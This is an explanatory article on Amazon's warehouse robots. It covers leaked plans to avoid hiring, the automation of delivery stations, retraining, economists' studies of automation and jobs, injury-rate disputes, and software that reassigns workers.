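Amazon is close to having more robots than employees, a milestone that has attracted headlines but has little economic meaning. *Amazon's HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans* (Koetsier, 2026) suggested that the two numbers were already roughly equal if one counts only employees in operations. But each robot adds one to the count, whether it is a pod carrier that takes over some of an employee's walking or a Robin that may do the work of seven sorters.

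A much better test would compare warehouses that received robots in a given year with similar ones that received them later. It would track the items handled and hours worked in each, as well as staffing at nearby Amazon sites to see whether jobs had only moved there. Amazon has these records and could let outside economists use them.

### The plan to sell twice as much with the same workforce

Amazon long maintained that its robots would not reduce hiring. Harnett and Kim (2017) reported its argument from the older Tracy warehouse: robots and people together filled orders faster, which brought in more customers and so required more employees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) wrote that Amazon insisted more automation did not mean it would hire fewer people. The company's enormous growth over the next two years fit that account.

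The documents that the Times described on October 21, 2025 point to a different aim. According to Prosper Show, an Amazon sellers' event that quoted from the article, executives told the board in 2024 that they hoped robots would let Amazon "continue to avoid adding" to its US workforce, even though they expected sales to double by 2033. News reports gave these figures from the documents:

- By 2027, Amazon could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States.
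- By 2033, the number could exceed 600,000.
- The robotics team's long-term goal was to automate 75 percent of operations.
- Automation would save about 30 cents on each item Amazon picks, packs and delivers.

Robotics and Automation News (2025) added that the total saving would be about $12.6 billion from 2025 to 2027. This is consistent with the saving of 30 cents an item. Together, the two figures imply 42 billion items, or 14 billion a year, which is close to the number Amazon's researchers say employees store annually.

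The expected savings are also consistent with the hiring figure. If the number of avoided jobs rose steadily from zero to 160,000 over the three years, they would add up to 240,000 years of work, and the savings would come to $52,500 per year of work. That is a plausible annual cost for a warehouse employee, including benefits. This match suggests that most of the expected savings were in labor, though it doesn't show that the plan will succeed.

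The 600,000 jobs in Amazon's plan are ones it would otherwise have added. Some headlines described this avoided hiring as replacement, including *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025), which quoted the Times itself as writing of "replacing more than half a million jobs with robots". Amazon has almost 1.2 million US employees. If the plan works exactly, the company will have about as many in 2033 as in 2025, though many of them will be doing different work.

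Gizmodo attributed the 600,000 avoided hires to steady headcount and doubled sales, but those alone would give a larger number. If each item still took the same labor, doubling sales would require about 2.4 million people, so keeping 1.2 million would avoid 1.2 million hires. The 600,000 figure depends heavily on how many people Amazon would need without the new automation, and the planners evidently expected only about 1.8 million. Perhaps they assumed that other improvements would save labor anyway, or that only half of the workforce has to grow with sales.

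Getting from 1.8 million to 1.2 million would require cutting labor by another third. Amazon's newer and more automated centers are about 25 percent more productive, Stenlund reported. If that means 25 percent more items per hour of work, then labor per item falls by

1 − 1/1.25 = 20 percent

and Amazon would still need 1.44 million people, 240,000 more than it has. The robots would have to become considerably better than those in today's best buildings, or take over work that no robot there yet does well.

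Robotics and Automation News also cited an internal memo, obtained by Business Insider, in which Amazon called its next generation of robots, including Vulcan, "critical to flattening" its hiring curve. Vulcan does two of the most common warehouse jobs, but Amazon doesn't expect to use it more widely until 2027, so other systems would probably have to replace most of the 160,000 hires Amazon would avoid by that year.

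### Amazon's replies

RetailWire reported that an Amazon spokesperson called the documents an "incomplete and misleading picture of our plans". The spokesperson said the materials appeared to reflect one team's view and did not represent the company's overall hiring strategy. Kelly Nantel of Amazon said the company planned to hire 250,000 people for the coming holiday season.

Amazon's reply that the documents reflect one team's view is partly reasonable. A robotics group has an interest in promising large savings, and another department may expect to use the same savings to hire. But Weise said in the radio interview that the documents included presentations to the board, which had encouraged the plan, so the plan had support beyond one team. Amazon's statement also included no alternative forecast of how many people the company expected to employ.

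The seasonal hiring is much weaker evidence against the plan, because Amazon could hire 250,000 people every autumn and still have the same number of permanent employees in 2033. The company declined to say how many of the holiday jobs were full-time, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Amazon robots may replace 500K-plus jobs in years ahead* (2025).

Udit Madan, who runs Amazon's worldwide operations, argued that the company uses what it saves in one place to create jobs in another. Weise cited the expansion of rural delivery as an example. Amazon said in 2025 that each new rural delivery station creates an average of about 170 on-site jobs. At that rate, it would need about 940 stations to make up for 160,000 avoided hires. Counting driving jobs would lower that number, but the rural program alone is unlikely to create enough jobs to make up the difference.

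Amazon's executives have become more careful about what they promise. City AM's *I saw inside an AI-powered Amazon warehouse* reported that unions were worried about the robots and that Amazon insisted automation would eliminate no jobs. But Tye Brady of Amazon Robotics refused to guarantee this when PoliticsHome asked him soon after the Times article. He described the robots as a way to augment people and asked how he could guarantee what the future would bring. In November 2026, Koetsier interviewed Ofori Agboka, a vice president for personnel, and wrote that automation could reduce future hiring, although Amazon's leaders stressed that they would always need people. His account is much closer to the leaked plan than to Amazon's 2019 position.

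### Automating the delivery stations

Delivery stations are the last stop before a package reaches the customer, and most of the work in them is still manual. Employees sort parcels, bag them and arrange them for drivers. *Amazon eyes ‘fully automated’ delivery stations* (Bishop, 2026) summarizes an August 2026 Business Insider report on Project Tetromino, an internal plan to automate these buildings.

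According to Business Insider, the planning document proposed spending $103 million on a pilot site in 2028, then adding five sites in 2029 and ten in 2030. Spending could exceed $530 million by 2029, or nearly $90 million for each of the first six sites. The stations would process packages 2.5 times as fast as current ones.

That speed would not necessarily reduce the number of employees by 60 percent. A package may pass through the building faster because it spends less time waiting, even if people spend just as long handling it. A delivery station also has about 40 processes, and the project concentrates on sorting and staging. If labor per package did fall by 60 percent, a station with 170 employees and the same volume would need 68.

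One possible supplier is Boxbot, a California startup. Its machines store packages on trays and release them in the order the driver needs them, which the company says is up to ten times faster than doing it by hand. Its chief executive would not discuss particular customers with GeekWire but said Boxbot had live systems in parcel delivery and other industries.

Amazon disputed this plan more specifically than it had the earlier documents. Its spokesperson Brad Glasser told GeekWire that the details were "inaccurate and don't reflect our current plans", and described the project as one of many early ideas that the company evaluates. Amazon gave Business Insider a similar denial of the spending and schedule. The figures are therefore best treated as an internal proposal, not a forecast.

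Even on the disputed schedule, the direct effect on jobs by 2030 would be small. Sixteen stations of 170 people would employ 2,720, although the first automated sites might well be larger than a typical rural one. The project matters more as a sign of which jobs Amazon hopes to automate next. It also complicates Madan's argument, because new delivery stations are one place where savings from warehouse robots are supposed to create work.

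### Technical jobs and retraining

Robots need people to install, watch and repair them. Stenlund reported that employees at Tracy monitor the robotic systems, clear jams and check that goods go where they should. Some have gone on to technical training in maintenance and robotics. On a tour in 2024, Fortune saw an employee use a joystick to steer a malfunctioning mobile robot. The Times report that Slashdot summarized in 2017 described a 21-year-old who had stacked 25-pound bins until a robotic arm took over the job. She then looked after several of the arms.

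Amazon says its most automated centers have about 30 percent more skilled jobs in areas such as engineering, maintenance and reliability. How many jobs that adds depends on how many there were before. If an older center has 3,000 employees, 150 of them in skilled technical jobs, a 30 percent increase adds 45 jobs. If labor per item falls by 20 percent overall, a robotic center handling the same volume needs 600 fewer people, even counting those 45. It would therefore have 645 fewer jobs of other kinds, more than 14 for each technical job added.

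The ratio would be less severe if the center started with more technicians or if its volume grew. But technical jobs could replace all the others only if the robots needed as much human labor as they saved, in which case Amazon would have little reason to buy them.

The company has also "upskilled" a little under half of its 1.56 million employees, which would be more than 700,000 people, by training them to work with advanced technology, FreightWaves reported. The figure covers training, not promotions, and an hour's instruction on a new workstation prepares people for very different jobs than a long apprenticeship in robot maintenance does. Because turnover is so high, many of the trained employees may also have left. Amazon could make its case much stronger by publishing how many people completed each program, how many then moved into a technical job, and how much their pay rose.

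Koetsier reported that Agboka called for more education and skills training to prepare people for the change. The move may be an improvement for employees who can make it. Nusca quoted Brady as saying in 2025 that Amazon aimed to eliminate every menial and repetitive job and would "never run out of things to do for our employees". But a company can have useful work for all its current employees and still hire far fewer new ones.

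Some jobs remain because robots are not yet good at them. People at Tracy deal with damaged products, wrong labels and misplaced items. They also load trucks, fitting packages of different sizes together without wasting space. Stenlund reported that Amazon is looking into automating loading too, so an employee who moves from sorting to loading may have to move again.

### What economists have found

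The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe three effects of automation on employment. In the *displacement effect*, machines take over tasks from people. In the *productivity effect*, lower costs lead to more sales or more spending elsewhere, which raises the demand for labor. In *reinstatement*, people take on new tasks, such as repairing the machines.

In a warehouse, the productivity effect depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices and faster delivery. If automation cuts a center's labor per item by 20 percent, sales have to rise by 25 percent to keep employment there unchanged. Suppose an average item cost $25 and every 1 percent cut in price raised sales by 2 percent (both numbers are invented). If Amazon passed the whole saving of 30 cents per item on to customers, the price would fall by 1.2 percent and sales would rise by 2.4 percent, about a tenth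 of the increase needed.

Faster delivery may matter more than price. Weise said Amazon's reports show customers buying more when orders arrive sooner. Growth in online shopping for other reasons also keeps warehouse employment up, but sales that a company would have made without robots shouldn't be attributed to them.

The best-known estimate of robots' overall effect on jobs comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* (2020), which compares local areas of the United States whose industries adopted many industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 with areas whose industries adopted few. To avoid mistaking local booms and slumps for the effect of robots, the paper relies on how fast the same industries adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent and the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points, which amounts to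 roughly 3.3 fewer jobs nationally for each robot.

The study supports the possibility of a net loss of jobs but gives no usable number for warehouses. Its data end five years before Amazon bought its first robots, and it covered industrial robots, mostly arms that weld, paint and assemble in factories. A small wheeled robot that carries shelves does much less. Many of Amazon's robots also work outside the United States. Multiplying the study's figure of 3.3 lost jobs per robot by Amazon's million robots would therefore be a mistake. The result, 3.3 million lost jobs, is about twice the company's entire workforce.

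Studies of individual companies often find the opposite. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, followed Spanish manufacturers. Those that adopted robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent within four years and employment by about 10 percent. By the formula above, labor per unit fell by roughly a tenth, but output grew more than enough to make up for it. Manufacturers that did not adopt robots lost jobs.

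Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found a similar pattern in France in *Competing with Robots* (2020). Only 598 of the 55,390 firms in their sample adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but they were large and accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. The adopters took on more people, but their competitors shrank so much that robot adoption was associated with lower employment overall.

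The French and Spanish results don't contradict the American one, because the effect on a company that buys robots can differ from the effect on everyone in its area or industry. Job growth at Tracy, or even across all of Amazon, is therefore compatible with either a net loss or a net gain once shops and rival warehouses are included. An estimate for Amazon would have to follow both its own employees and those of the businesses it takes customers from.

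Robots may not reduce total employment everywhere. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen, Jens Suedekum and Nicole Woessner found that robots in Germany reduced manufacturing jobs but new service jobs fully offset the loss. Existing factory workers tended to stay with their employers and take on new tasks. Most of the adjustment fell on young people, who found fewer openings in manufacturing.

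Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, expects the productivity effect to far outweigh job losses. In June 2026 he argued that AI would lead to a shortage of labor, because people have "endless" things to do and AI will lower the barriers that now stop them (The Business Times, *AI will lead to labour shortages, Amazon founder Bezos says*, 2026). Even if people do have endless things to do, the new work may not suit displaced workers or be in the same towns. Wilkins (2026) argues in *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots* that needing fewer people also weakens employees when they bargain over pay and conditions. That could happen without layoffs, since an employer that can meet rising demand with robots has less to fear from people who refuse a job or leave one.

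The German pattern is probably the closest to what Amazon's documents describe. Current employees keep their jobs or move to different ones, and the loss falls mainly on people the company never hires. Whether those people are better or worse off depends on what other work is available near them, and Amazon's own employment figures can't show that.

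## How the robots change the work that remains

People in Amazon's robotic warehouses walk and lift less than people in its traditional ones, but they repeat the same movements more often and may have to work faster. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) found that severe injuries were about 40 percent less common in the robotic warehouses, while minor ones were 77 percent more common.

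### From the aisles to the station

In a traditional warehouse, a picker walks the aisles with a cart and may have to crouch or climb to reach items. With pods, the picker stays at a station and software controls the queue, according to BTW Media's *Amazon Robotics at one million machines*.

Suppose it takes a picker 12 seconds to find, take out and scan an item, and 24 seconds to walk to the next one. That makes 100 items an hour. If the next pod is ready after 3 seconds instead, the same person can pick 240 items an hour without handling any of them faster. Over ten hours of picking, the number of reaches rises from 1,000 to 2,400. (These numbers are invented.)

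The walk also gave the picker's arms a rest. In the example, the arms rest two thirds of the time in the aisles but only a fifth of the time at the station. Spider's Web likewise says that some natural breaks between movements disappear when the goods arrive by themselves.

Further automation can make the job even narrower. Vulcan handles the highest and lowest shelves, which saves employees from climbing and crouching but leaves them reaching to about the same height each time.

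### Who sets the pace

Brad Greenwood, a business professor at George Mason University who co-wrote the study, argues that robots like Amazon's differ from earlier automation. In an October 2026 interview with Ars Technica, quoted by Wilkins, he said that most automation over the past century took a dangerous task away from workers and did it somewhere else. A welding robot behind a fence, for example, removes the burns and fumes, and the people elsewhere in the factory can carry on much as before.

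Greenwood said that Amazon's robots work close to people and that "the robot has the ability to dictate the pace of work". Pace is probably more important for pickers, who meet the pod carriers only at the edge of the station. The quoted remarks are about risk and pace, though Wilkins took the interview to mean that robots are pushing people out of the workspace.

Machines set the pace of work long before Amazon had robots. The study's title presumably refers to a 1952 episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. The belt carries the chocolates away even if nobody has wrapped them, whereas a pod can stay in place until the picker has finished. The robots therefore make a higher pace possible, but the pressure to keep it up depends largely on Amazon's targets, which the company could lower while keeping the robots.

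### Fewer severe injuries, more minor ones

The study covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses in the United States from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Burtch and his co-authors counted an injury as severe if the employee had to miss work. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) gives broken bones and traumatic falls as examples. Non-severe injuries include sprains, strains and repetitive-motion problems that often lead to lighter duties but no missed work. A strained wrist that keeps someone off picking for a month counts as non-severe if they can do other work in the meantime.

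Both results can be true because they have different causes. Pickers who no longer climb for stock are less likely to fall, but they are more likely to strain a shoulder when they make more than twice as many reaches. Burtch and colleagues attribute the rise in minor injuries at least partly to more intense work, and also point to the work becoming less varied.

A simple comparison of the two kinds of warehouse can't establish this, because Amazon didn't choose at random which buildings would get robots. The robotic ones may also differ in age, size or the goods they handle. A better test is to compare how much injuries rise in each kind during busy periods. Suppose minor injuries in a traditional warehouse rise from 3 a week to 4 before Christmas, while those in a robotic warehouse of the same size rise from 5 to 8. The increase is 2 larger in the robotic warehouse, and the building's age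 or layout can't easily explain that, since neither changes in December. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Burtch and colleagues extended it with a third comparison.

George Mason University reports that the increase in minor injuries was especially sharp during busy periods such as the winter holidays and Amazon's annual Prime Day sale. This supports the explanation that the pace of work causes these injuries, but doesn't prove it, because busy periods also bring longer shifts and inexperienced temporary staff, and robotic warehouses may rely on both more than other warehouses do.

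Some of the change could also come from how managers handle injuries. If a robotic site has more light work to offer, an employee with a sore back may stay at work there but go home at a traditional site. The same injury would then be recorded as non-severe instead of severe. This could partly explain both results, though it seems unlikely to explain why minor injuries rose most when the warehouses were busiest.

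It would be wrong to add the two percentages and conclude that robotic warehouses have 37 percent more injuries. They are percentages of different numbers. If a traditional warehouse has S severe and M minor injuries, the study's results imply that a comparable robotic one has

0.60S + 1.77M

The total therefore depends on how common each type was to begin with. The table shows three invented cases, each starting from 100 injuries.

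| Traditional warehouse | Robotic warehouse | Change in total |
|---|---|---|
| 80 severe, 20 minor | 48 severe, 35 minor | −17% |
| 66 severe, 34 minor | 40 severe, 60 minor | none |
| 40 severe, 60 minor | 24 severe, 106 minor | +30% |

The total number of injuries rises only if minor injuries made up more than about 34 percent of the original total. Even then, employees might prefer the robotic warehouse, since a broken hip is much worse than a sore wrist. But a company that measures safety only by lost workdays would see the drop in severe injuries and miss the rise in minor ones.

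### What employees say about it

The researchers also analyzed thousands of Reddit posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People who worked alongside robots described the job as "not physically exhausting" and "better than working at a legacy FC" (a traditional fulfillment center). They also wrote that they had to meet much higher targets, in some cases two to three times as many picks. Some reported burnout, while others said the repetition made them "zone out".

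People who post about their jobs are not a representative sample, and the researchers couldn't check each claim. But these limits apply to both kinds of warehouse, so comparing them is more informative than counting complaints about either.

The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, collected nearly 1,000 responses from Amazon employees in an online survey in February 2021. According to *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the center said employees agreed that robots had sped up the work and forced them into fast, repetitive movements. A union survey may attract people with grievances. Amazon's account may lean the other way, since it comes from Ofori Agboka, the personnel executive, who told Koetsier that employees working alongside the newer robots were "excited and energized". The Reddit posts are compatible with both accounts,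 because a job can be easier on the legs but more mentally tiring.

### The dispute over Amazon's injury rates

American employers report injuries to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator. The usual rate is

R = 200,000 × n / h

where n is the number of injuries and h is the total hours worked. A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so R is the number of injuries per 100 full-time employees. A warehouse with 180 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 6.

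In two reports, published in May 2021 and April 2022, the Strategic Organizing Center found higher injury rates at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others, using data that Amazon submitted to OSHA for 2017 to 2020. Robotic sites had 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers in 2019, more than 54 percent above the rate at the other sites, according to the center's figures quoted in OnLabor's *Amazon’s Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers*. Journalists at Reveal had already found a similar gap in internal records from more than 150 warehouses, where injury rates were 50 percent higher at sites with robots, according to Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020).

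These figures seem to contradict the 40 percent fall in severe injuries because the center defines a serious injury more broadly than Burtch and colleagues do. It counts any injury that makes an employee miss work or move to lighter duties. That includes the strained wrist, which Burtch and colleagues class as "non-severe."

The definitions probably don't explain the whole difference. If robots cut injuries with missed work by 40 percent and raised those with lighter duties by 77 percent, the two together would rise by 54 percent only if lighter-duty injuries were about four times as common as missed-work injuries in traditional warehouses. The rest of the difference may come from the method, because the center compared averages directly, without accounting for other differences between the buildings.

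The center represents unions that want to organize Amazon's employees, so it has an interest in the result, but the injury counts come from Amazon. Amazon objected to Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said that the recovery time it grants employees inflated the numbers. Recovery time is a fair objection to comparing Amazon with employers that grant less of it. It is a less convincing explanation for why Amazon's robotic warehouses look worse than its others, unless the robotic ones grant more time off.

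The Strategic Organizing Center's *Amazon’s ‘Safe’ New Robot Won’t Fix Its Worker Injury Problem* suggests that the robots led managers to raise performance quotas, which would fit the Reddit posts. Higher quotas would also make the injury rate per hour an incomplete measure. If employees at a robotic site pick twice as many items an hour and have 54 percent more injuries an hour, they have 23 percent fewer injuries per item. Amazon could then truthfully say that each item causes less harm, even though each employee faces a greater risk during a shift.

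Del Rey reported, however, that by Amazon's count, injuries in 2023 were 8.5 percent lower at robotic sites than at non-automated ones. This comparison and the earlier one could both be right, since they are four years apart and may not count the same injuries. Newer stations such as Sequoia's, which require less crouching and reaching, may have reduced injuries. Injury rates for each type of site in every year since 2017 would show whether robotic warehouses became safer.

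The company's most favorable figure is a 43 percent drop in recordable incident rates over six years, which Koetsier reported from his interview with Agboka in November 2026. A recordable incident is, roughly, any work injury that needs more than first aid. The figure is a company-wide trend with no comparison group, so it can't show how much the robots contributed. Better training, lower quotas or a more experienced workforce could also reduce injuries. In his summary, Koetsier partly credits Proteus, but that robot works at too few sites to have contributed much.

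The union center's trend is much less flattering to Amazon. The Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure To Deliver* (2025) reports that Amazon's overall rate fell about 9 percent, from 6.6 injuries per 100 workers in 2020 to 6.0 in 2024. Amazon had set out to halve its rate by 2025. The two trends cover different years, and Amazon's may include other countries. If the rate was unusually low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted warehouse work, starting from that year makes the decline look much smaller.

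The center found 5.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024, compared with 3.0 at other companies' warehouses. *Amazon Says Its Injury Rates Are Down* (Fanger, 2024) reports that a review by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, found that Amazon's warehouse workers suffered a disproportionate share of injuries. Amazon compares itself with averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and describes its progress as steady and meaningful. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of robots, because Amazon also differs from other employers in its quotas, staff turnover and delivery times.

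### Software that moves employees between jobs

Amazon is also testing software, called Full Facility Load Balancing, that recommends where employees should work. Business Insider described it on June 18, 2026, based on internal planning documents. According to AI Brief's *Amazon tests AI system for moving warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the software forecasts package volumes, recalculates staffing needs about every three minutes, and recommends moving employees between jobs. If boxes pile up where people load outgoing carts, for example, it may suggest bringing over two employees from a quieter area.

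The documents projected savings of nearly 7 million hours of labor and $193 million a year, or about $28 for each hour saved. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) adds that Amazon aimed to bring the system to all its robotic fulfillment centers in North America during 2026. Amazon called the savings figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models. It also said managers remain in charge and the software only gives them information faster.

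Seven million hours is a year's work for about 3,500 full-time employees, far fewer than the number of hires Amazon hopes to avoid by using robots. The effect on the working day could be larger. Workers presumably spend many of those hours waiting for work, so saving that time could also take away rest. But moving from picking to loading uses different muscles, and George Mason University lists task rotation among the ways to make robotic warehouses safer. Whether the software reduces strain or adds to it will depend on whether it accounts for what each person has already done that day.

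Some managers have resisted the system. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), a summary of Business Insider's July follow-up, says they complained that the software missed what was happening on the floor and overreacted to brief slowdowns. The second complaint is plausible. If an average of 100 packages arrive every three minutes, chance alone will take the number below 90 or above 110 more than a quarter of the time. Moving people also takes time. Stenlund reported that the Tracy warehouse covers about 130,000 square meters, and walking 300 meters across it takes more than three minutes.

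Amazon had complaints about the managers too. The Chinese site IT之家, citing the follow-up, reported that some managers had kept more people than they needed and edited time records to hide the hours. Others asked engineers to turn the automation off. According to the internal documents, recommendations alone were not enough, and the goal for 2026 was to have the system enforce them.

Amazon's spokesperson rejected the main premise of that story. He said the company was testing the technology in a small number of US warehouses, that managers still made the final staffing decisions, and that it would adjust the system in response to results and employees' feedback. Amazon also said some of the quoted passages came from an early planning document and did not describe the current system. These replies are about the present, so they don't rule out stricter enforcement later. For now, a manager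 who knows that an employee has a sore shoulder can ignore a recommendation to move that person to loading. If the system enforced its recommendations, it would need that information too.
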